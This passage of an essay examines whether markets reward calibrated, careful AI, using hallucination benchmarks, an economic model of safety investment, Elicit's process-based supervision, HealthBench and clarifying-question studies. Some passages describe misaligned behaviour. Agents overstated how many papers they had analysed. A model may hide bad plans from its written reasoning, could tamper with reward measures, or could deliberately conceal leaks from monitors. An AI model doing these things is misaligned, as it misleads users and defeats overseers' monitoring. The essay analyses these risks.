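As with the safety milestones proposed for the EU, more knowledge alone can raise a model's score. A model that answers every question scores 0 if it gets half of them right and 44 if it gets 72% right. Two of the leading models got high scores in different ways. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, a proportion Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is only 11%, which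 together with its score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and less than 5% wrong.

The next table shows how the two models would score under different penalties, assuming they gave the same answers each time.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 59 | 68 |
| 1 (the benchmark's rule) | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
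| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. Claude might decline more often if it were told that the penalty was high, so the bottom rows probably understate its score. But a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Claude, which makes nearly five times as many errors as Gemini.

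The hallucination rate can mislead buyers in the opposite direction. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions. It gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it didn't get right. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question, so buyers also need the accuracy figure.

Developers don't seem to have trained their models on the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on these questions were almost identical to scores on questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is reassuring for buyers who want to use such tests, although developers would have more reason to cheat if large contracts depended on the results.

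Tests of this kind have also begun to count toward the scores that developers advertise. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its main index of model quality and added AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues had criticised MMLU-Pro as one of nine benchmarks that mark answers only right or wrong. But models had largely mastered the tests that Artificial Analysis removed, and it probably dropped MMLU-Pro because of that, not because of its scoring. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a score that subtracts a point for each error.

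Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark with Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Models produce legal documents, and a document with a serious hallucination, such as an invented case, gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. The benchmark doesn't penalize a model for attempting a document it can't write well.

These benchmarks reward a model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which is only one part of calibration. They don't measure how confident the model is in the answers it does give. No one can say how much of the improvement since 2025 the benchmark caused, because models got better at most things over that year and developers had other reasons to reduce errors, including complaints from customers.

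### Companies that pay for the mistakes

A company that offers its customers a chatbot has a stronger reason to care about errors than a person who enjoys being agreed with. Suppose each right answer saves the company $5 in staff time and each wrong one costs it $15 in refunds and complaints, which is equivalent to gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 3 for a wrong one. If its customers asked questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, the company would gain about $2,200 per 1,000 questions from Gemini 4 Carbon and $100 from Claude Fable 5.1, so it could afford to pay about $2,100 more for Gemini. Real customers mostly ask easier questions, which would narrow the gap. A company could replace these invented dollar amounts with figures from its own records, but someone using a chatbot at home could rarely work out their own.

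*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety this kind of self-interest would produce. One developer supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers their costs, but it sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency pays for the consequences. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce these errors by paying for more safety training. The developer invests first, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies then decide how much safety training to add, and compete for customers.

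In simplified notation, the cost of errors for each unit an agency sells is

cost of errors = b ÷ (safety training)^β

Here b measures how expensive errors are, and β measures how quickly more training reduces them. An agency keeps paying for training until the last dollar spent on it adds only a dollar to profit.

Competition raises this spending above the level that would maximise the agencies' combined profit. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can sell more. It counts all the extra sales as a gain, although some are taken from its rivals. For five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply 53% more safety training behind each agency's chatbot than would maximise combined profit. With two agencies, the excess is 15%.

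However, more competition doesn't necessarily make products safer. Extra rivals also reduce each agency's sales and profits, so it gains less from cutting its costs. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces safety training by about 17%, even though the amount is then further above the industry's ideal.

The industry's ideal level also differs from society's, which Tsoy calculates as the level that would maximise profits and consumers' gains together. With five agencies, the market falls about 3% short of society's ideal. The true shortfall would be larger, because the calculation leaves out any harm that errors do to the consumers themselves. When competition is fierce enough, the market can exceed this level too.

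Another reason the developer may underinvest is that its safety training benefits every agency, but its fees capture only part of that benefit. Suppose a $20 million improvement would be worth $10 million to each of five agencies, but the developer can negotiate fees equal to only 30% of that value. It would collect $15 million and lose $5 million on an improvement worth $50 million to its customers. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each negotiates alone, and none wants to pay for an improvement that its rivals will also enjoy.

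This suggests a role for organised buyers that the evidence on government purchasing doesn't show. Hospitals or insurers that jointly promised to pay for better calibration could fund an improvement that none of them would buy alone, without needing legal power over the developer. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the developer could have a similar effect, and that taxes on the companies that benefit could partly fund the subsidy.

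In the model, the developer also invests more in safety when customers pay a fixed subscription than when they pay for each unit of text. Charging by the unit makes every use more expensive, so customers use the system less and the developer earns less from improving it. Many developers charge business customers by the unit.

Tsoy's results may make the market look better than it is, because they assume that companies notice every error and know what it costs, and that safety training never makes the system less useful. The safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. Tsoy also assumes there is only one developer, which may understate the pressure on real developers, whose customers can switch to a more reliable rival. Tsoy doesn't estimate the real-world cost of errors, so the model can't be used to predict how much more companies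 would pay for a reliable system.

The model covers frequent, fairly small errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency that has to refund customers after bad advice can learn over a year how often that happens. It can't learn the cost of a disaster from past refunds, and it would pay for only a tiny part of the damage if a disaster harmed millions of people who had never been its customers. Business demand could therefore make chat assistants much more accurate about cancelled bookings while giving developers almost no reason to work on the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

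## Elicit and other products chosen to advance careful reasoning

Most users and benchmarks don't reward careful reasoning, so some people have tried building products for users who need it. Ought, a non-profit research lab, made the clearest attempt with Elicit, a research assistant meant to steer AI toward being more useful for research, planning and long-range forecasting than for persuading people or keeping them engaged. Ought designed the first version for forecasters, who used it to express their beliefs as probabilities and track how these changed. By 2021 it had moved on to scientific literature reviews, partly because researchers already cared about good reasoning.

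### Checking steps as well as results

Ought distinguishes two ways of training an AI system. Under outcome-based supervision, the developer rewards good final results regardless of how the system reaches them. Under process-based supervision, people break a task into steps they understand, then train and check the system on each step.

Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. An outcome-based system could learn from users' ratings of its answers. Ought's process-based version first establishes what kind of supplement and benefit the person has in mind, then searches for studies. For each study, it checks whether the participants resemble the user, whether the researchers ran a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It summarises the studies that pass, or loosens the question and searches again if none do. If the system uses a study of pregnant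 women to advise a 60-year-old man, a reviewer can find and correct the step that went wrong, whereas a low rating would show only that the user disliked the answer.

One of Ought's two reasons for preferring this approach is that it can work where nobody can observe the outcome. A developer learns within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but may wait decades to learn whether a policy forecast was right. If developers can only train on results, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick results, such as persuasion. Breaking a slow task into short, checkable steps would let AI help with it too.

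The other reason is safety. Any measure of success is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system might find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job well. A system has fewer opportunities to do this if people understand what each part of it is for and reward each part only for serving that purpose.

Splitting up a task has drawbacks, though. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the system gets all six right only 74% of the time. A developer can often do better by training the whole system on the final result, so that the parts adjust to each other, but people may then no longer understand what each part does. Ought admitted that systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. A commenter on Ought's post doubted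 that any developer would resist the pressure to train systems this way, and thought process-based systems were more likely to win on cost, because developers could reuse general-purpose parts in many products.

### From non-profit project to company

Ought (2023) announced in September 2023 that its independent board had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in it and expected to do very little for the next few years.

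In a post that October, Elicit said it would show users that they could demand transparency and show other companies how to provide it. It said this would lead the developers of large models to support this kind of product.

The number of users has grown quickly, from about 1,500 a month in 2021, by Ought's count, to more than 400,000 a month in February 2025, by Elicit's. Elicit raised another $22 million that month at a valuation of $100 million. Its monthly users were less than 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly two months later. Elicit now claims more than 5 million researchers on its website, which probably includes everyone who has ever used it.

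Elicit's current product is an AI agent that searches papers, clinical trials and other sources such as company filings. Academics are the largest group of users, but Elicit also has contracts with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview with Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. Some of these customers want to apply the same procedure to thousands of genes or documents, and Byun said Elicit can guarantee that each one is treated the same way. The agent plans the work by writing a short program in a language Elicit designed, which has commands for tasks such as screening a paper or extracting a figure. Ordinary software then runs the program exactly as written.

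Stuhlmüller described an informal test that illustrates why this matters. Elicit's staff asked several AI agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the staff asked how many papers the agents had analysed, the general-purpose models replied that they hadn't done all 100. A customer who read only the finished report wouldn't have known this. Elicit competes with these products, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows the kind of failure that process-based supervision should catch.

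An outside test of Elicit gave mixed results. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's extractions with data that people had extracted for seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. After the researchers refined their instructions on a few articles, 70 of the 90 instructions gave more than 87% accuracy, though accuracy tended to fall on new articles. When they repeated the extractions from different user accounts, the values matched 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations matched only 46% of the time and the stated reasoning 30%. Two different explanations can both be valid, since a paper may report the same figure in several places. But a reviewer who approves the reasoning in one run can't assume that the next run will use it. The researchers concluded that Elicit could assist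 human reviewers but not replace them. Elicit has since rebuilt much of the product.

### Who pays for a good process

Elicit has found that the tasks its founders care about most are hard to sell. The company explains in *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, that organisations like to buy things with clear, measurable benefits, but better reasoning about an uncertain decision rarely has such benefits. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D* gives the example of choosing which protein a new drug should act on. A wrong choice can look right until the second phase of human trials, three to five years and several hundred million dollars later.

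Buyers also have few independent ways to compare products on such decisions. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* is an attempt to provide one, with 40 tasks based on 26 cases of failed reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit's own agent ranked first, which is weaker evidence of its quality than ranking first on another organization's benchmark would be.

The customers who do pay often work under rules that require them to show how they reached a conclusion. Researchers who write systematic reviews follow published standards for reporting how they chose their studies, and drug companies have to justify their claims to regulators and insurers. Elicit benefits from this demand but didn't create it. Advocates of steering AI might therefore have more success focusing on professions with such rules, or persuading other professions to adopt them, than promoting a careful product to people who don't have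 to explain their decisions.

### How deliberation reached the market

AI systems that reason in steps reached a mass market, but mainly through outcome-based training. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer or run the code. If a model tries a problem ten times and succeeds only in the three attempts where it checks its own work, training makes it more likely to check its work, even though nobody has judged any of the steps.

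Elicit's *Against RL*, written soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1, quotes the company's admission that an early version of the model reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, accepting slightly worse performance for more readable text. It had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but reported that these were hard to define and judge, and that the model could learn to exploit the reward. Models can therefore game measures of process too, especially when another AI model does the judging.

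Ought's work probably had little to do with the arrival of these models. AI companies had a strong commercial reason to develop deliberation because it made their models better at mathematics and programming. Someone who had paid developers in 2022 to build systems that reason in steps would have seen them appear within three years and could easily have taken the credit, though the payment might have made almost no difference. This fits the economic model's prediction for a property that complements capability.

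The market supplied deliberation that leads to more correct answers, which is only part of what Ought wanted. Many products hide most of the model's reasoning from users. Stuhlmüller believes that OpenAI no longer shows that reasoning even to business customers like Elicit without special permission. He also doubts that AI companies do much to check whether a model followed a sensible procedure, though he stresses that this is speculation. A subsidy for reasoning that outsiders can inspect might therefore have had much higher additionality than a subsidy for reasoning in general.

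Elicit now depends on models trained with reinforcement learning, a method it criticised. *Against RL* warned that the method could be "an incredibly unsafe dead end" for very capable systems, but predicted that it would have many successes first. By April 2026, Elicit was observing that models had improved far more at tasks with easily checked results than at others, as Ought had expected. Its strategy now is to make hard-to-check tasks easier to check, for example by recording where each claim came from and testing whether the claims are consistent. In the interview, Stuhlmüller joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they committed to checking the process, and said that how much to check the process versus the output was still an open question.

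Safety is another argument against rewarding a model's written reasoning. Developers read this text for signs that a model is planning to misbehave, and a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Elicit avoids part of this problem by looking at what a system does. If a system draws conclusions about a study's methods without opening the methods section, a log of its actions will show this regardless of what the model writes.

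### Forecasting as a test of calibration

Forecasting, Elicit's original use, comes closer than literature review to selling calibration itself. A forecaster states a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and anyone can calculate the score. If a model gives each of 100 clinical trials a 30% chance of failing and 30 of them fail, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). If it had said 50% each time, it would have been off by 20 percentage points and scored 0.25. A customer who paid according to the score would be paying directly for better probabilities.

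Evidence from 2026 suggests that models have improved but that calibration is still a serious weakness. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first stage of its training and much less so after later training. Stuhlmüller thought the probabilities that current models state in words were probably better than those researchers used to extract from inside GPT-4, but he finds them very unstable. A model might estimate a trial's chance of failure at 30%, then raise the estimate when the user points out that researchers have published little on the drug, which an expert would usually have considered already. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos, which Elicit cites, also lists calibration as a weakness, although the model invents facts much less often than its predecessors.

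An ordinary forecasting benchmark could miss this instability. If it used only neutral questions, a model that estimates 30% when the question is neutral and 50% after a leading remark would get the better score of 0.21. People who use the model for real decisions often reveal what they hope or fear, so a buyer should ask each question in several ways and compare the answers. The model should change its estimate when it receives new information, but not because the user repeats a fact it already had.

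Training a model on the results of past forecasts would be outcome-based supervision, with the limits that Ought described. It could work well for questions that resolve within weeks, but it would give little direct feedback on 30-year forecasts. A model that predicts next month's events well may still be poor at predicting a policy's effects over several decades. Real events are harder to manipulate than user ratings, as long as the forecasting system cannot influence them.

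### Selling safety tools

Other people want to sell products that make AI systems safer, rather than applications that need careful reasoning. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that some of these safety products can be profitable and also reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems and is building tools to monitor and control coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in the argument as well as experience of the market.

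Hobbhahn's main condition is that improving the product for customers also makes the most advanced AI systems safer. This requires future systems to resemble current ones. He expects the AI that automates AI research to be a larger version of today's language models, with improvements such as better memory. Even if people can no longer read such a system's reasoning, it will probably still send readable code to other software for some time, which a monitor could inspect.

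Customers' problems must also overlap with the more dangerous problems. Sometimes the same safeguard helps with both. If a company restricts which files each account can open, it limits what a dishonest employee can steal and what a misaligned AI agent can do with the employee's account. In other cases, a method developed for one problem can be adapted to the other. A good system for detecting when agents leak company secrets might be easy to adapt to detect agents secretly working against their developer.

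This overlap is less certain when an agent is trying to avoid detection. Suppose one monitor catches 99% of accidental leaks but only 10% of leaks that an agent deliberately hides, while another catches 95% of accidental leaks and 60% of hidden ones. A company whose agents cause 1,000 accidental leaks and no deliberate ones would buy the first monitor, because it would catch 990 leaks and the second only 950. The second would be far more useful against a misaligned system. Customers would discover this only if they tested the monitors on staged deliberate leaks, and they would choose the second only if they cared about the result.

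Hobbhahn thinks the market could become very large, because companies will need to oversee AI wherever they use it. Computer security accounts for about 5% to 10% of spending on information technology, and a similar share of spending on AI would be far more than philanthropists now give to AI safety. Revenue would pay for computing power, which matters if AI systems come to do much of the safety work. Customers would also supply examples of real failures that researchers can't easily get.

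But a market that large would attract companies with no interest in reducing extreme risks, and they might build the same tools soon afterwards. Funders who want their money to change what gets built should then prefer work that ordinary investors would neglect. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on using AI to improve human reasoning, advises against projects that commercial interests or general progress in AI will soon overtake. A safety company can still make a difference by building the tools earlier, or by adding the features that matter for advanced AI before customers ask for them.

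### Drift toward what sells

The main objection to commercial safety work is that companies gradually do more of what sells and less of what they set out to do. Hobbhahn accepts that they can get "pulled sideways" toward short-term profit. Critics often cite Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now competes to build the most capable models. Its defenders reply that its market position gave it the influence to resist the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Non-profits can also drift toward work that appeals to grant-makers or academic journals, and they can work on the wrong problem for years with no loss of customers to alert them.

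Elicit's history gives the objection some support. In 2022, a reader suggested that Ought focus less on commercial success and more on designing safe systems. Ought replied that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. The company that took over Elicit does need revenue. Elicit said in 2026 that it had to start with problems that would earn enough, and it chose to concentrate on health economics, in which drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. It acknowledged that much of this work is persuasion, because the companies are trying to convince health authorities to pay for their drugs. Ought had wanted AI to be better at research and planning than at uses such as persuasion.

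The drift is only partial, because drug companies have to support their claims with evidence and Elicit still sells them a process they can inspect. Elicit also describes health economics as a first step toward decisions in government and AI policy. In the meantime, it suggests helping regulators too, so that each side has to meet a higher standard of reasoning. Helping regulators would make its work more useful to the public, but drug companies can probably pay more for the software than the officials who check their claims.

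## Medical advice and software engineering as flagship applications

Literature reviews are a small market compared with medicine and software engineering. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In both fields, users often leave out something the system needs to know, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. Users in both fields might therefore favor a system that asks questions and says when it is unsure.

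### How physicians wrote HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that language models wrote most of the conversations to doctors' specifications. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good or bad reply would contain and gave each item between −10 and +10 points. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which items a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

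Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. In context-seeking, the user has left out an important detail and the model should notice. In responding under uncertainty, the model should express doubt where the evidence or the user's account is unclear. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a user who demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to say anything more. Their company's medical assistant earned points for replying that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little information.

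*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reproduces some of the physicians' criteria for a case of nausea and vomiting. A reply earns 7 points for asking about details such as fever, current medication and possible pregnancy, and 8 for recommending emergency care immediately. It loses 6 if it recommends emergency care without first seeking more context or identifying warning signs. On these three criteria, a reply that only recommends emergency care scores 2, one that only asks questions scores 7, and one that does both scores 15.

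However, a high HealthBench score doesn't show that a model asks questions. When the urgency depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, a model can earn credit either by asking about it or by giving conditional advice, such as "go to hospital if you also have a fever". *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) analysed 453 of the emergency conversations, and physicians had judged that the urgency depended on missing information in 180 of them. Conditional advice is reasonable in medicine, since users can usually check for a fever themselves.

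The scoring also favours long replies, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B scores 41.9 on HealthBench's hardest conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.6. KMed's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and Sol's 1,700. After an adjustment for length, KMed's score falls to 25.3 and Sol's rises to 41.2. Without this adjustment, a model that lists advice for every possible case has an advantage over one that asks a short question.

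The uncertainty theme covers only part of calibration, because it grades a model's wording and not the probabilities behind it. But its criteria include whether a reply hedges about the wrong things or expresses too much or too little doubt, which the US purchasing order does not cover.

### Scores since 2024

The scores of OpenAI's models on the full test rose from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 41.8 for o1 and 59.8 for o3, which was released in April 2025. The next table gives later length-adjusted scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The Hard set contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations. The Consensus set uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional is a separate test of how well models help clinicians.

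| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

These scores aren't directly comparable to the earlier ones, because o3 reasoned at length before replying, the two Instant models answer quickly, and OpenAI didn't adjust the earlier scores for length. The newest score is GPT-6 Astra's 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, according to a comparison by the AI company Vellum.

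The August report has no scores by theme, so it doesn't show whether context-seeking and uncertainty improved faster than the rest. An earlier OpenAI chart shows error rates falling from o3 to GPT-5, from 3.4% to 0.4% for urgent situations and from 6.2% to zero for adapting advice to local conditions, but it gives no error rates for context-seeking or uncertainty.

*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) comes closest to showing a trend. It tested three successive models on the 78 HealthBench conversations that mention eyes or vision, and it reports scores by skill instead of theme.

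| Skill | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Communication quality | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Instruction following | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Context awareness improved most, while accuracy showed no net change. This is weak evidence that context-seeking improved faster than the rest, because there were only 78 conversations and context awareness also includes adapting to the user's country and profession. The table is even less informative about uncertainty, because HealthBench counts it as part of accuracy.

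Two other studies each scored a single product. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. They earned 62% of the available points on emergencies, 47% on uncertainty and 35% on context-seeking. The study counted only accuracy and completeness, so the context-seeking score doesn't measure whether the summaries asked users for more information. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that a small medical model scored 76 on uncertainty, one of its three best themes, but that context awareness was among its two weakest skills on the Hard set. Expressing doubt may be easier for current systems than noticing what the user left out.

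Developers could settle the question without running HealthBench again. It already labels each conversation with its theme, so a company that has run the whole test can calculate the theme scores from its existing results. A hospital could require these scores before buying.

### Whether medical chatbots ask

HealthBench grades a single reply to a fixed conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people ask about their own health. In the largest of its four studies, 130 Americans each tried two Google chatbots in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special instructions. The other was trained to ask for missing details and displayed its best answer so far in a separate column. The ordinary chatbot asked nothing in 90% of its first replies and asked a specific clarifying question in 8%. The modified one asked a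 clarifying question in 88%.

The ordinary chatbot's failure to ask questions is a problem because patients often don't know which details are relevant. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which models identified medical conditions accurately when given complete descriptions. When members of the public acted out the same cases and described them to the models, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level people reached without AI. A hospital that tests a model only on complete descriptions could greatly overestimate how much it will help patients.

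Participants rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. But they showed no clear preference when they had to say which one they would use next time, which is the measure closest to a developer's revenue. Sycophantic chatbots got better ratings and also made people more likely to return. If these results hold more widely, developers gain less from chatbots that ask patients good questions than from chatbots that agree with them.

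The layout of the reply also affects whether people answer the chatbot's questions. In an earlier round of the study, the chatbot placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The final comparison changed the layout and the chatbot's behaviour together, so it can't separate their effects. It also measured satisfaction rather than whether the advice was right.

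OpenAI reports progress on the same fault. It gave physicians unlimited time and internet access to write replies to health questions, then had other physicians compare these with its models' replies. GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models or the physicians did. The physicians were writing single replies for a comparison, so this doesn't show that doctors ask too little in a consultation.

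### The cost of a wrong guess in software

A programming agent can't easily give conditional advice, because it has to build something. Suppose a client asks for a booking system that handles refunds. The client might want to refund every cancellation or only those a manager has approved. An agent that picks the wrong meaning may write hundreds of lines of code, along with tests that check for the wrong behavior, before anyone notices.

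If answering a question takes the client 5 minutes and a wrong guess takes 2 hours to check and rework, asking saves time on average whenever the guess has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Deciding when to ask therefore depends partly on calibration, because the agent has to estimate that chance well. An agent that estimates the chance at 2% when it is really 20% won't ask, and the client will lose 24 minutes on average to save 5.

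Coding tools now include steps that raise these questions earlier. Claude Code's plan mode works much like a simple chatbot, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, so the user can discuss the work before the agent changes any files. By default, the agent also needs permission to edit files or run commands, though users can switch to automatic approval. Permission requests protect less against misunderstanding than planning does, because a user can approve twenty sensible edits without noticing that together they implement the wrong refund policy.

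*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps a coding agent. It used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question an AI model that played the client and knew the full requirements. A second AI model checked each reply before the agent saw it. After asking its questions, the agent had to build the software without further help. The table shows how often two of the tested models produced software that passed every test.

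| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, questions allowed | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions improved success rates far more than the remaining differences between models did. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs after asking questions, and the worst completed 39%. But asking questions only partly made up for the missing requirements. Luna's success rate was 26 percentage points lower than with the full requirements.

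The experiment tests how well agents ask questions, but not whether they would choose to ask them. Li and colleagues told every agent to clarify important details, set no limit on the number of questions, and gave each one a client who always answered. Real clients get tired of questions. *ClarEval* (2026) accounts for this by also measuring how efficiently an agent gets the information it needs.

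Other benchmarks remove information from tasks that were originally complete. Li and colleagues describe one, Ambig-SWE, that leaves details out of software bug reports and checks whether the agent recovers them by asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a similar method to find which kinds of missing information are most closely associated with failure, then lets the agent ask questions before starting work. Such results could show developers which questions are worth a user's time.

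### Agents that stop and agents that keep going

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions from ordinary use, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it.

Claude classified the reasons for these stops. In 35% of cases the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Most of the others were requests for test results, passwords or approval. When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

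Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that plan mode may have affected the figures. The study also compares simple and complex tasks over the same period, so it doesn't show whether Claude asks more or fewer questions on the same task than it did a year earlier.

Users also want agents that work for longer without them. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervised the agent, but more often by interrupting it, which they did in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

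Customers who want agents to work unattended for long periods should value questions at the start and dislike them later. If a developer leaves an agent to work overnight and it stops at midnight to ask something, it may do nothing until morning. If it guesses instead, it wastes the night only when it guesses wrong. Early questions can cover much of what an agent needs. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the original request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, when an agent working alone would have had to guess.

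The main exception is an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. An agent that recognised these actions could therefore stop before each one without slowing down much.

### Whether the habit carries over

A flagship application would do more for alignment if a system that learned to ask clarifying questions in one field also asked them in others. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model to ask about ambiguous programming tasks and another copy on the same tasks with complete instructions. They would then give both copies medical conversations, some of them missing details. If the first copy asked more questions than the second only when details were missing, the skill would have transferred. If it also asked more when nothing was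 missing, it would have learned only to ask more often.

The existing evidence is much less direct. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but its figures on how often Claude asks come from a single programming product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether aligned behaviour extends to new situations, including some that the company wrote after training. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

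Comparing models across benchmarks doesn't help much either. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Three of those models also appear in SWE-Clar, where ranking them by how well they understood the client's requirements gives the same order, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-5.6 Sol second and Kimi K3 third. But the orders of three models would match by chance one time in six, and a generally better model would do well on both tests even if nothing had carried over from one to the other.

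The Google researchers found that skill at asking questions did not fully carry over within medicine. Their first prototypes asked useful questions about the causes of symptoms but served people less well when they wanted to know how to manage a condition, so the researchers had to redesign the chatbot to handle both. Choosing the right questions depends on knowledge of the subject, so a system trained to question software clients may ask a patient questions but not the right ones.

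### Customer demand, general progress or safety aims

Models could be getting better at asking questions and expressing doubt because customers pay for it, because more capable models do most things better, or because developers want safer systems. The evidence is most useful for judging the explanation that general capability is the cause.

In software, general progress seems to account for much of how well models understand requirements. Across the nine models in SWE-Clar, scores for understanding requirements and for building working software had a correlation of 0.89. Part of this correlation is built into the test, since an agent that misunderstands the client will usually build the wrong thing. The two abilities don't always go together, though. GLM-5.3 Flash understood the requirements about as well as GPT-5.6 Luna but completed ten fewer jobs.

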